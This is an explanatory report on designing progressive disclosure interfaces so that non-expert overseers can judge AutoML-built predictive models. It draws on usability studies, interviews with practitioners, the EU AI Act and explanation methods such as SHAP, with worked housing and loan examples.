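# Progressive disclosure interfaces for non-expert oversight of automated model building

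## What is automated model building, and what does a non-expert overseer have to judge?

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses the data preparation, algorithm and settings of a predictive model with little human input. A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones, for instance to estimate whether a borrower will repay or a patient will return to hospital. AutoML lets people with no training in machine learning produce such models. People who also lack this training, called non-expert overseers here, often have to approve, use or stop the models. A progressive disclosure interface shows them a simple view first (the default layer) and gives further detail only when they ask for it or reach a later step.

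In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) introduced an early tool that picks an algorithm and its settings together. They hoped it would help non-experts, many of whom chose algorithms by reputation or left every setting at its default. The meaning of "automated machine learning" (AutoML) has since broadened. *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2023) found that some writers define AutoML by its aim of freeing domain experts from dependence on data scientists, while others define it by the steps it automates. It also found no agreement on whether AutoML includes deploying the model. A definition that includes deployment is more useful to an overseer, because a model affects nobody until it is in use.

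### From spreadsheet to model

An imaginary city housing office wants to phone tenants before they fall behind on rent. An arrears officer, who knows the tenants well but has never written code, exports a spreadsheet of 5,000 past tenancies, one per row. The columns include rent, income and length of tenancy, and the last one records whether the tenant missed rent in the following six months, which one in five did.

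The officer uploads the file and picks the last column as the thing to predict. Khuat and colleagues divide a machine-learning project into problem formulation, data engineering, model development, deployment, and monitoring, and they expect problem formulation to be the last phase that still needs a person. A person is needed there because a tool can build a good model of the wrong target. If the officer had picked "received a reminder letter", the model would have predicted whom the housing office sends reminders to.

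Next, the tool prepares the data by filling in blank incomes, perhaps with the median, and turning words into numbers. Then it constructs features, the inputs the model will use. It might divide rent by income to make a new column and drop a column that adds nothing. It tries many combinations of algorithm and settings, scores each on rows it held back, and presents a ranked list. The officer picks the top entry and clicks a button to deploy it. From then on, a housing adviser can type in a tenant's details and get back a prediction such as "likely to fall behind", usually with a probability.

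Many mistakes made here will not show up in any later score. Suppose the spreadsheet has a column for "payment plan agreed", which staff fill in only after a tenant has missed rent. The column will predict arrears very well in the old data, including the held-back rows, but it will be empty for every tenant the office is thinking of phoning. An arrears officer would notice this immediately if the interface showed which columns drive the predictions, but a data scientist new to the office might well miss it.

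### The search problem

Thornton and colleagues called the middle of this process the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem. A hyperparameter is a setting that somebody must fix before learning starts, such as how many cases a branch of a decision tree must hold before it may split. In words, the task is to choose the pipeline with the lowest average cross-validated loss. In symbols:

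$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda}, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

The *pipeline* is an algorithm $A^{(j)}$ from a menu $\mathcal{A}$, together with its settings $\lambda$. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) still uses this formulation and adds data-preparation steps to the menu, so that each candidate runs from raw columns to prediction.

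*Loss*, written $\mathcal{L}$, measures how bad the predictions are. In Auto-WEKA, it is the misclassification rate, the share of cases the model gets wrong.

*Cross-validated* describes how the tool measures that share. If the tool has 4,000 rows and $k$ is five, it splits the rows into five parts of 800, builds the pipeline on four of them, and scores it on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. If the five error rates are 13, 15, 12, 16 and 14 percent, the *average* is 14 percent. Many tools also offer scoring on a single held-out portion, which takes less computation.

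Finding the candidate with the lowest error is hard because there are so many candidates. Auto-WEKA had 39 classification methods, of which 27 stood alone, 10 wrapped around another method and 2 combined up to five others. It also had three ways of searching for useful columns and eight ways of rating them. Nobody can try every combination of methods and settings, so Auto-WEKA used Bayesian optimization. The software keeps a rough statistical model of how error depends on the settings, and uses it to find the candidate with the greatest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the lowest error so far, counting zero if it would do worse. It tests that candidate, updates the rough model and repeats until the time budget runs out. One version can discard a weak candidate after testing it on only one of the five parts of the data, and picks every second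 candidate at random in case the rough model is misleading. On 21 datasets, the approach often did much better than standard selection methods.

"Best model" on the officer's screen means only the best model the search had found when time ran out, as measured by a loss that somebody chose or left at its default. One such loss, the misclassification rate, counts a missed tenant and a needless phone call as equal mistakes.

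### What the score covers

Before the search began, the tool set aside the other 1,000 rows as test data. It used the 4,000 training rows to build and compare models. The test data has to be separate because a model can fit the quirks of the rows it was built from, and because the pipeline with the lowest measured error rate probably got there partly by luck. Suppose 200 pipelines all have a true error rate of 14 percent. If their measured rates varied independently over 4,000 rows, the luckiest pipeline would show about 12.5 percent. Real pipelines share the same rows and tend to get the same cases wrong, so the winner's error rate is usually understated by less than this, but it is still understated. Only rows that played no part in the search give a fair estimate.

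If the fair figure is 86 percent accuracy, the model is right on 860 of the 1,000 test rows. But 200 of those tenants fell behind, so a rule that predicts "will pay" for everyone, like the 0-R option in Auto-WEKA, would already score 80 percent. The model's 140 errors could be 50 needless calls and 90 missed tenants, in which case it misses 45 percent of the people the office wanted to find. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use. Khuat and colleagues note that people may accept disliking 40 percent of recommended songs, while a 20 percent false-positive rate in recommended convictions would be abysmal.

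The test rows also come from the same spreadsheet as the training rows. Later cases may differ from that data, which is called distribution shift. If the city takes over an estate full of pensioners, or the government starts paying housing benefit straight to landlords, the screen will still show 86 percent, but that figure will describe a population the office no longer serves. The office will find out only if somebody has arranged to compare predictions with outcomes, which in this case arrive six months later.

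### Where the answer flips and where it fails

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its output switches from one answer to another. Its error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The terms are easy to confuse, but a picture of the decision boundary does not show which cases the model gets wrong.

Suppose the housing model uses a single rule and flags tenants whose rent exceeds 40 percent of their income. The decision boundary is the 40 percent line, which anyone can understand. Now suppose that tenants with irregular pay start missing rent at 30 percent, and that tenants whose benefit goes directly to the landlord never miss it. The model is wrong about irregular earners between 30 and 40 percent and about the direct-payment group above 40 percent. An accurate drawing of the 40 percent line shows neither group, and the spreadsheet may not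 have a column that separates them.

For a yes-or-no model, the error boundary runs exactly where either the model's answer or the true answer flips, but not both. Where both flip together, the model is either right on both sides or wrong on both. An overseer can map the decision boundary by feeding the model any number of invented cases and watching the output, but mapping the error boundary requires true outcomes, and enough of them for each kind of tenant. Even with those outcomes, the most anyone can map is an error rate for each region, because two tenants with identical rows can fare differently. Distribution shift can also move the error boundary while leaving the decision boundary in place. On the day the benefit rule changes, the decision boundary is still at 40 percent, but the error boundary has moved.

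Here, an explanation means any display meant to show why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. It mostly provides information about the model's rule, and it becomes evidence of a mistake when the viewer can compare it with something they know about tenants.

### Who can notice, judge and intervene

Khuat and colleagues sort the people around an AutoML system into a technical group, a business group (which includes domain experts and project managers), a regulatory group and end users. They thought technicians were still central, because few systems worked unattended and business staff commonly needed a technician to translate for them. The housing office has no technician, so the domain expert does that work, and a language-model agent can now do it too.

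| Person | What they see | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears officer, the domain expert who builds | The data, the ranked list, whatever detail the tool offers | Target, rows, columns, choice of model | The project, before anyone else relies on it |
| Head of service, the manager who approves | A summary, often the officer's | Conditions of use, such as a human check before each call | Deployment, and later the whole model |
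| Housing adviser, the official who uses it | One output at a time | The response to one tenant | A single wrong output, if the office allows overrides |
| Tenant, the person affected | A phone call, or no phone call | Wrong facts on file | Nothing directly; a complaint may lead someone else to act |

The tenants the model misses are in the weakest position, because they never receive a call they could complain about.

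Overseeing a model requires the ability to notice that an output or the whole model is wrong, the judgment to decide what to do about it, and the power to do it. People often have one of these without the others. The adviser may learn on the phone that a flagged tenant has just started a well-paid job, and so notice the mistake, but have no way to record a different answer in the software. The head of service could switch the model off with one email, but sees only the figure "86 percent" and so may not notice when the model is wrong.

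Judging is easy to overlook in a yes-or-no case because it seems to need no separate step, since anyone who rejects "will fall behind" has also chosen "will pay". If the model estimates an amount of money, an adviser can be sure that the figure is wrong without knowing the right one. Judging the model as a whole requires a comparison. A head of service who learns that the model misses 45 percent of future arrears still has to ask how many the office found before, when it relied on the officer's memory.

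Overseers do not always need technical training to notice a fault in a model. According to Khuat and colleagues, auditors typically lack data-science expertise, but a simple invented scenario can still expose a serious fault. In their example, a model allocates a health budget to minimise infections. A test case might reveal that it withdraws care from infected people, which ends the epidemic sooner by letting them die. A non-expert can see what is wrong with this once shown the case. An interface can present such cases, but overseers' power to act on them depends on their employer and, in some places, on their legal duties.

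### An idea from office software

Progressive disclosure is older than any of these tools. Xerox announced the Star, a personal computer for offices, in April 1981. *Designing the Star User Interface* describes its intended users as business professionals who handle information. Objects in a Star document had settings panels called property sheets, which appeared only on request and even then hid some settings. According to a caption in GUIdebook's *The Xerox Star*, the designers wanted to avoid overwhelming people, who usually needed only to see an object's style and perhaps change it.

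The best-known experiment followed in 1984, when John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM's Watson Research Center reported it in *Training wheels in a user interface*. They took a commercial word processor and disabled functions that tended to lead beginners into trouble. The menu choices remained, but anyone who picked a blocked one got a message that it was not available. One group of beginners learned on this version and a control group on the full program. The training-wheels group learned substantially faster and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. The control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from error states that the other group could not reach.

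Related experiments supported this result. Carroll and Carrithers, in *Blocking learner error states in a training-wheels system*, reported more efficient learning in two experiments, one with people who learned by doing and one with people who learned by the book. In *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, Catrambone and Carroll (1987) moved learners on to the full program. Those who had started with training wheels handled the advanced functions better than those who had trained on the full program throughout.

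Two decades later, Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, looked for a drawback to hiding commands. They gave 30 people who were new to PowerPoint a simple task and then a longer, harder one. Ten had all 260 commands from the start. Ten began with only the 44 basic commands on screen and got the full set for the harder task. Another ten could see most of the advanced commands, marked as unavailable, during the simple task. The people who began with 44 commands found the basic ones faster than those with the full interface, and nine of the ten said they would rather keep the small version. Everyone then took a memory test on 20 advanced functions that neither task had used. After a correction for guessing, those who had begun with the small version recognised 3.1 of them, against 7.1 for those who had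 the full interface throughout, even though everyone had used the full interface for the longer task, which took 26 minutes on average. Starting with the small version did not measurably slow people down on the advanced steps of that task, but with ten people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest delay. Findlater and McGrenere also cite Bannert's *The effects of training wheels and self-learning materials in software training* (2000), a less tightly controlled comparison across 11 text-processing courses, as a sign that users of graphical software may not see the value of training wheels.

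A few forgotten commands are an acceptable drawback in a word processor, because a beginner who needs a footnote will look for the footnote command. Nothing in the arrears officer's work prompts a similar search for missed tenants when the screen shows 86 percent and a green tick. The 1984 experiment also prevented user mistakes by blocking actions. Hiding a model's fault does not stop the model from making mistakes, and it leaves the person who might have caught the fault with less information. None of these experiments hid a fault from anyone, so their good results do not carry over to interfaces that do.

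In *Progressive Disclosure*, an article of July 2026, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen treats the 1984 study as the classic evidence for progressive disclosure. Nielsen says that risks and anything else that bears on a decision should still appear on the first screen, since "a hidden alarm costs an incident". Some of the article's other advice conflicts with this. Nielsen would put the features people use most on the first level and the rest on the second, but people may seldom open warnings about a model's faults. Nielsen would also show an AI system's answer first and leave the error bars and "confidence caveats" one tap deeper. The 90 missed tenants are a confidence caveat, and they bear directly on a head of service's decision whether to approve the housing model.

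## What do non-experts ask to see, and what does oversight require them to know?

A designer can choose what goes in the default layer by asking people what they want to see, or by working out what they would need to know to catch a bad model. Researchers have mostly asked people what they want, and most of those people already knew machine learning.

### People who build or receive models without training

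The closest study of untrained builders is *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, by Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018). They interviewed 14 people who were building models for their own purposes, including a botanist and an artist who makes wearable robots. None had a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. The researchers also interviewed 10 professional consultants whom some of these people had hired, and collected 98 survey responses from self-described non-experts.

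Most of the builders started from a dataset they happened to have and then looked for something to predict. They saw a model as a device that takes in data and returns a prediction and a score. When the score was too low, they tried the tool's other algorithms, and when that failed, they changed the goal. An arrears officer working this way could start by trying to predict missed rent, get a poor score, and end up with an accurate model that predicts something the housing office doesn't need to know.

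Many of the builders judged a model only by its percentage accuracy, and flawed or even invalid models sometimes went into use as a result. Yet none of the 14 expressed doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did. The consultants believed, though nobody measured it, that a client's trust depended on how involved the client had been in building the model. They therefore presented the model after every round of debugging and kept the algorithm explainable even when that somewhat reduced performance. If they were right, an interface that guides people through a model step by step may raise their trust in bad models as well as good ones.

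Most of these builders were trained software engineers, and only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program at all. They also knew their subjects well. Even when working with a consultant, they took the lead in interpreting the data and stopping manipulations that made no sense. The arrears officer has the same subject knowledge but lacks the engineering background.

People who receive a finished model seem to react differently. Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022), in *Are Metrics Enough?*, interviewed seven data scientists and six subject matter experts at a large pharmaceutical company. The subject matter experts worked in areas such as drug safety and finance and used models without building any, so their position is close to that of the head of service who has to approve the housing model. They felt overwhelmed by the data scientists' presentations, held back from asking questions,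 and doubted that the models fitted their needs. Charts sometimes left them more confused, including residual plots, which show how far each prediction fell from the true value. The data scientists then resorted to single figures such as the mean squared error, which were not enough for someone who had to recommend for or against using the model.

Unlike the untrained builders, who looked at a score and had too few doubts, the pharmaceutical experts had doubts but did not voice them. Suh and colleagues proposed annotated charts and worked examples from the experts' own field, and tried them in a sample presentation. Subject matter experts who saw it said they felt more comfortable discussing the model and better equipped to assess its risks. This feedback does not show whether they would have caught a faulty model.

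### What people rank first

In two studies, people sorted cards that each named one thing an AutoML tool could show. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) gave 27 cards to 20 students with machine learning experience, after dropping one recruit who knew too little about it. The students ranked evaluation metrics first and charts of model performance second, followed by how the tool had prepared the raw data and what each column meant. They ranked how the tool chose its hyperparameters last.

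The card about how the tool split the data into training and test portions ranked 24th. This is odd, because a score means little if the search used the test rows, and these students probably knew that. Perhaps they took a proper split for granted. A non-expert overseer is even less likely to ask about the split, so the interface should show it by default.

Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *XAutoML*, ran a similar exercise with 24 cards and 36 people before designing a tool of the same name. 44 percent of participants called themselves data scientists, 31 percent domain experts and 25 percent AutoML researchers, though many said they did not fit fully into a single role. Each person looked at screenshots of a commercial AutoML product, then ranked the cards. The table gives the average rank of five cards, where 1 is the most important and 24 the least.

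| Information | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| What the input columns mean | 7.9 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| A simple stand-in model that explains one prediction | 9.5 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| The complete processing pipeline | 16.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| How the tool chose the hyperparameters | 17.8 | 14.7 | 7.7 |

The domain experts cared about performance and the data. They had little use for the names of algorithms because they lacked the background to interpret them. This supports moving pipeline diagrams and hyperparameters to a deeper layer reasonably well, especially as the students also ranked hyperparameters last. It supports building a separate interface for each group less strongly, since only eight of the 24 cards showed a statistically significant difference between groups. The domain experts were also not all new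 to the subject, as their average confidence in building their own pipelines was 2.3 out of 5, with a wide spread.

The domain experts also ranked explanations of single predictions fairly high. Zöller and colleagues imagine a physician using explanations to choose a model of heart disease risk. The physician rejects the top-ranked model because it relies heavily on the patient's sex, and picks the runner-up, whose explanations seem more sensible. But sex is a well-established risk factor for heart disease. Experts who judge explanations by their own beliefs can accept or reject a model for a bad reason when those beliefs are wrong.

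A bigger problem with both card sorts is that participants were asked what mattered most for establishing trust, while an overseer also needs information that could end it. Neither set of cards included error rates for particular groups, the cases where the model is unsure, or the changes that would make it fail. Participants could write their own cards, and seven of the 36 did, but most of those cards were requests for a way to modify the candidate models. The rankings therefore cannot show whether non-experts want to know which people a model fails.

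The information that sways people may also differ from the information they rank highly. Before sorting the cards, the 20 students had reviewed packets of screenshots from a commercial tool that had built four models for approving loans. The standard packet already contained several accuracy measures and a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer. An enriched packet added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool had constructed its features. Every student saw the standard packet and one enriched packet, in random order. After the standard packet, 17 of the 20 would not have deployed any of the models, but after an enriched one, 16 would have deployed a model. Average trust in the tool was also higher after an enriched packet (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2), as was self-rated understanding (4.0, compared with 3.6).

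Neither addition showed which applicants the models got wrong. The data charts could still have given a trained reader a legitimate reason for confidence, for instance by showing that the data covered the right range of people. The diagram of feature construction is harder to defend. The students ranked that kind of information 25th out of 27, yet nine of the ten who saw the diagram would have deployed a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the data charts, a difference that means nothing in groups this small. A display that people considered unimportant still went along with a large change in what they were willing to approve. Drozdal and colleagues did not establish whether the models deserved deployment, so the extra trust may have been justified or misplaced.

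### What practitioners report

Three interview studies describe how people use AutoML at work. They are good evidence about the tools but not about laypeople, because nearly all the participants had technical training.

For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 17 analysts and 12 managers. Only one of the 29 was a newcomer without formal training in data science. Eight were active users of AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but had no plans to use it. Participants wanted AutoML for its speed, but good charts took time to make. One said that the manual part, where a person has to visualise something, was "getting cut out as much as possible". Crisan and Fiore-Gartland concluded that visualisation can do a poor job of balancing speed against human oversight. Part of the problem was that people had to switch programs to draw a chart. The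 interviews leave open whether people learn from charts once they have them.

Several of these practitioners worried about untrained colleagues using AutoML, and one likened careless use of it to "giving a loaded gun to a child". Their worry should be discounted somewhat because they have a professional interest in the value of their own training. Their more specific observations were that a person can see when a forecast is clearly wrong, while the tool may not detect it, and that some analysts would not know what to do next, where a data scientist might. So the practitioners mostly doubted people's judgment about what to do, not their ability to notice a fault. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland were more pessimistic, arguing that people who could not build a model without AutoML may have very limited ability to identify errors at all, and that they need heavy guidance and guardrails.

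Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 AutoML users for *Whither AutoML?* (2021). The users had an average of five years' experience with machine learning, and only two were novices. They rated transparency lowest among their tools' qualities, at 2.8 out of 5 averaged across four kinds of tool, compared with 4.4 for ease of use. One data scientist had used a tool that reported 94 percent accuracy, but the team found much lower accuracy when they tried the model themselves. They spent a couple of hours examining how the model worked, and eventually went back to building models by hand. A non-expert, such as an arrears officer, would probably have accepted the reported accuracy without testing the model.

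The two novices did not clearly want more detail. One got drawn into exploring all the model types the tool offered, and gained a few percentage points of performance but took longer. The other complained that the tools were hard to customise, then decided during the interview that the existing controls were enough. Two people are too few to settle the question, but both cases fit the argument for keeping detail out of the default layer. Xin and colleagues found that charts and similar aids were not enough for people to justify a model to others in high-stakes work. Six of the 16 participants had switched to fully manual development, which most non-experts cannot do, to get the control they wanted.

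Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 people who used AutoML in their jobs, all with at least two years' experience of machine learning. One remembered a tool whose only metric for classification was precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive. The housing model flags 160 tenants in the test data, and 110 of them fall behind, so its precision is 69 percent. That figure leaves out the 90 tenants who fall behind but aren't flagged.

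Another interviewee described a check that needs little training. Before relying on new credit scores from AutoML, the interviewee's company compared them with its previous model's scores and treated a big difference as a sign of possible trouble. The housing office could likewise compare the model's list with the names the arrears officer would have picked. The disagreements would show the officer which tenants to look at first, though agreement would not prove the model right, since both could miss the same tenants.

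Practitioners also had to explain models to outsiders, and several redrew the tool's charts because the built-in ones did not work for clients. One interviewee warned that too many technical details confuse clients, and added that leaving details out also stops other people from copying the idea. Whoever decides what an overseer sees first may therefore have reasons other than clarity for leaving details out.

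### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its oversight requirements on what the overseer's job demands rather than on what overseers want to see. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one.

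Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that deployers can understand. These must state what the system is for, what it can and cannot do, how accurate it is, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training and test data.

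Article 14 requires that a system's design enable the people overseeing it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. The design must also let them disregard or override an output in a particular case, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Awareness is a modest demand, because a person can be aware of the bias and still accept a wrong answer. Experiments on human oversight test whether people resist the bias.

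Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act covers.

These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but amendments made in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027.

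A company that builds a hiring model with an AutoML tool and then uses it would probably be both provider and deployer. The HR manager who built the model would then have to write the information that Article 13 requires, as well as read it. Few HR managers could write it without instructions from the tool on what to include.

*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on AutoML in hiring, suggests that the tools fall well short of this. Narayanan audited eight tools, four with graphical interfaces (including DataRobot and Dataiku) and four code libraries. The audit simulated a business user trying to find bias, apply a remedy and produce a compliance report. In a separate test, Narayanan ran hiring data through each tool. Very few of the tools had dashboards that compared results across demographic groups. Most gave users no meaningful way to override or adjust fairness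 decisions, and few had built-in monitoring for bias after deployment. Most tools that reported on fairness gave the final figures without explaining what caused a gap.

The audit did not rely on HR staff, so it is better evidence of what the tools lack than of what staff would do with them. Narayanan's judgment that many interfaces encourage people to trust outputs too much is plausible but would need testing with users. The thesis is also about fairness between groups, but a model can treat every group equally and still be too inaccurate to use.

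Different measures of fairness can disagree about the same model. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of people selected. A model satisfies equalized odds if its error rates are the same for each group. Suppose that 30 percent of one group of applicants and 20 percent of another are suitable for a job. A model that selects exactly the suitable people satisfies equalized odds, because its error rates are zero for both groups, but it has a demographic parity difference of 10 percentage points. A designer who puts only one of these measures in the default layer chooses a definition of fairness for the overseer, who may never learn that there were others.

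### Questions an overseer must be able to answer

Overall accuracy is the only item that people rank at the top of their lists and the law also requires. Otherwise, people's priorities have little in common with the legal requirements. The table lists five questions an overseer must be able to answer about any model, the parts of the Act relevant to each, and the rank of the closest card in each of the two card sorts.

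| Question | In the AI Act | In the card sorts |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict? | Intended purpose (Article 13) | No card on the target; the meaning of the input columns came 4th for students and 2nd for domain experts |
| For whom was it tested? | Information about the test data, where appropriate (Article 13) | How the tool split the data came 24th of 27 for students; the other sort had no such card |
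| How often does it err, and for whom? | Accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups (Article 13) | Overall metrics came 1st in both; no card on errors by group |
| When is it unsure? | Ability to interpret the output correctly (Article 14) | No card |
| What would make it stop working? | Circumstances that affect accuracy (Article 13); monitoring (Article 26) | No card |

People can easily get the first question wrong, even though it sounds trivial. The housing model predicts whether a tenant will miss rent in the next six months, not whether a phone call would prevent it. A head of service who confuses the two may expect the model to reduce arrears even if the calls do not work.

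The answer to the second question is the 1,000 past tenancies in the test data, none of which are from an estate the office takes over later.

On the third question, the housing model misses 90 of the 200 tenants who fall behind. Suppose that 80 of those 200 have irregular pay, and that the model misses 60 of them but only 30 of the other 120. Its miss rate is then 75 percent for tenants with irregular pay and 25 percent for the rest, so the overall rate of 45 percent describes neither group. The office might decide to use the model for tenants with steady pay and have the officer review the others by hand, but only if someone has broken the errors down this way.

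An overseer can tell when a model's prediction is uncertain only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 tenants a 60 percent chance of falling behind, about 60 of them should do so. Even a model that is well calibrated on the test data may give a very confident but unsupported prediction for a tenant unlike any in the spreadsheet.

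The arrears officer has the greatest advantage over the software on the last question. The officer will probably hear about a new benefit rule before it takes effect, well before any missed payments show up in the data. But to see that the rule threatens the model, the officer has to know which columns the model relies on.

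## How can a model's limits be shown to someone without technical training?

To answer questions like these, an overseer depends on what the interface displays. The common displays are easiest to judge on a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of pounds:

$$z = 0.1 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt} - 2$$

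The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. The expression $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into an estimated probability of repayment, and a score of 0 gives 50 percent. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 4 − 2.4 − 2 = −0.4. Their estimated probability of repayment is about 40 percent, so the lender refuses the loan.

The models that AutoML tools build usually have many more inputs and no formula a person could read. Most of the displays below still work on them, because the software only has to run cases through the model and record its outputs.

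### Splitting up one prediction

The refused applicant, or an overseer who has to defend the refusal, will want to know what lowered the score. SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show how much each input contributed to a single prediction. They start from the model's average prediction, called the base, and each input's contribution moves the prediction up or down from there.

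*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) shows how to calculate each input's contribution in a linear model like this one. If the inputs are independent, each contributes its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant earns 50 and owes 10, the base score is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.0. Income contributes 0.1 × (40 − 50) = −1.0, and debt contributes −0.2 × (12 − 10) = −0.4. Together they lower the score from 1.0 to −0.4. An interface can draw a long bar for income and a short one for debt, so people can see which mattered more without doing algebra.

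The loan score is a plain sum, so it makes no difference which input the software considers first. In most models it does, and even here the order matters once the display switches from scores to probabilities. An applicant with average income and debt has a repayment probability of 73.1 percent. Lowering the income to 40 takes off 23.1 percentage points if the software does it first, but 24.4 points if it has already raised the debt to 12. SHAP averages over every possible order, which gives income 23.8 points and debt 9.2. (This simplified version starts from the average applicant, whereas SHAP proper starts from the average of everyone's predictions.) In general, the contribution of input $j$ is

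$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all $M$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the software knows only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. Two inputs make four possible groups and 20 inputs make more than a million, so the software normally estimates the answer from a sample.

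Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has three attractive properties at once. The contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a contribution of zero, and an input whose effect grows in a revised model never gets a smaller contribution. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes $v(S)$ as given, and somebody has to choose how to calculate it. This means deciding what to assume about an input that is treated as unknown.

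That choice can reverse the explanation. Suppose applicants who earn 40 owe 6 on average, and applicants who owe 12 earn 51 on average. The calculation above filled in the unknown input with the average for all applicants. If the software instead uses the average for applicants with the same known input, knowing only the income gives an expected score of 4 − 1.2 − 2 = 0.8, and knowing only the debt gives 5.1 − 2.4 − 2 = 0.7. Income's contribution is then the average of (0.8 − 1.0) and (−0.4 − 0.7), or −0.65, while debt's is −0.75. Debt now appears as the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

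Aas and colleagues prefer the second calculation and warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. There is also a case for the first, since it follows the formula the lender uses. An overseer looking at the two bars cannot tell which calculation produced them.

### From one applicant to all of them

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw one for income, the software sets every applicant's income to 20, leaves their debts alone and averages the scores, then does the same at 30, 40 and so on. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, write this as

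$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\bigl(\boldsymbol{x}_i^{x,j}\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the model and $\boldsymbol{x}_i^{x,j}$ is applicant $i$ with input $j$ changed to $x$. For the loan model, the plot is the straight line 0.1 × income − 4, which crosses zero at an income of 40. The refused applicant earns exactly 40 and might reasonably complain. The line is for an average debt of 10, though, and this applicant owes 12. A curve drawn for this applicant alone, which statisticians call an individual conditional expectation curve, crosses zero at 44.

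Averaging can hide an effect completely. If a higher income raised half the applicants' scores and lowered the other half's by the same amount, the partial dependence plot would be flat, and income would seem not to matter. Plotting a separate curve for each applicant would show the two groups.

The What-If Tool, a free program from Google, draws both kinds of curve. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe a machine-learning researcher who used the program on a model already in service. The researcher expected one input to have a large effect, but its curve was flat in every case the researcher opened. A previously unnoticed bug was stopping the input from reaching the model. A subject expert could spot such a flat line without knowing any statistics. Wexler and colleagues had hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but their users turned out to be more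 technical, partly because the tool requires a trained model and a dataset. An AutoML tool supplies both, so that obstacle is smaller for its users.

Permutation importance ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them. Suppose the loan model gets 80 of 1,000 test applicants wrong. The software shuffles the income column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, and counts again. If there are now 230 errors, the importance of income is 150 extra errors. If shuffling debt instead produces 140 errors, the importance of debt is 60. In symbols, with $L$ for the loss and $\pi$ for the shuffle:

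$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(\boldsymbol{x}_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(\boldsymbol{x}_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

A weakness of both shuffling and partial dependence is that they create people who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch describe a medical model with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men, and those predictions are guesswork because the training data contained none. In the lender's case, a spreadsheet with columns for income and tax paid would produce applicants who earn 100 but pay the tax of someone who earns 15.

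Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated, and set each input's true effect themselves. For random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three inputs with the same true effect, and often above one with an effect 20 percent larger. For linear models, it ranked the inputs correctly. The problem therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, a combination that an AutoML search will often produce. Later work, including *TRIP* (2025), found the same inflation, and *TRIP* offers a test for it. The usual remedy is to shuffle an input's values only among similar cases, but according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this can make a correlated input look much less important than it is.

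Importance also depends on how much an input varies in the test data. If nearly all the test applicants owed about £10,000, shuffling their debts would change little and debt would rank near the bottom. The model would still subtract 0.2 for every thousand pounds owed, and the lender would discover this when applicants with larger debts arrived.

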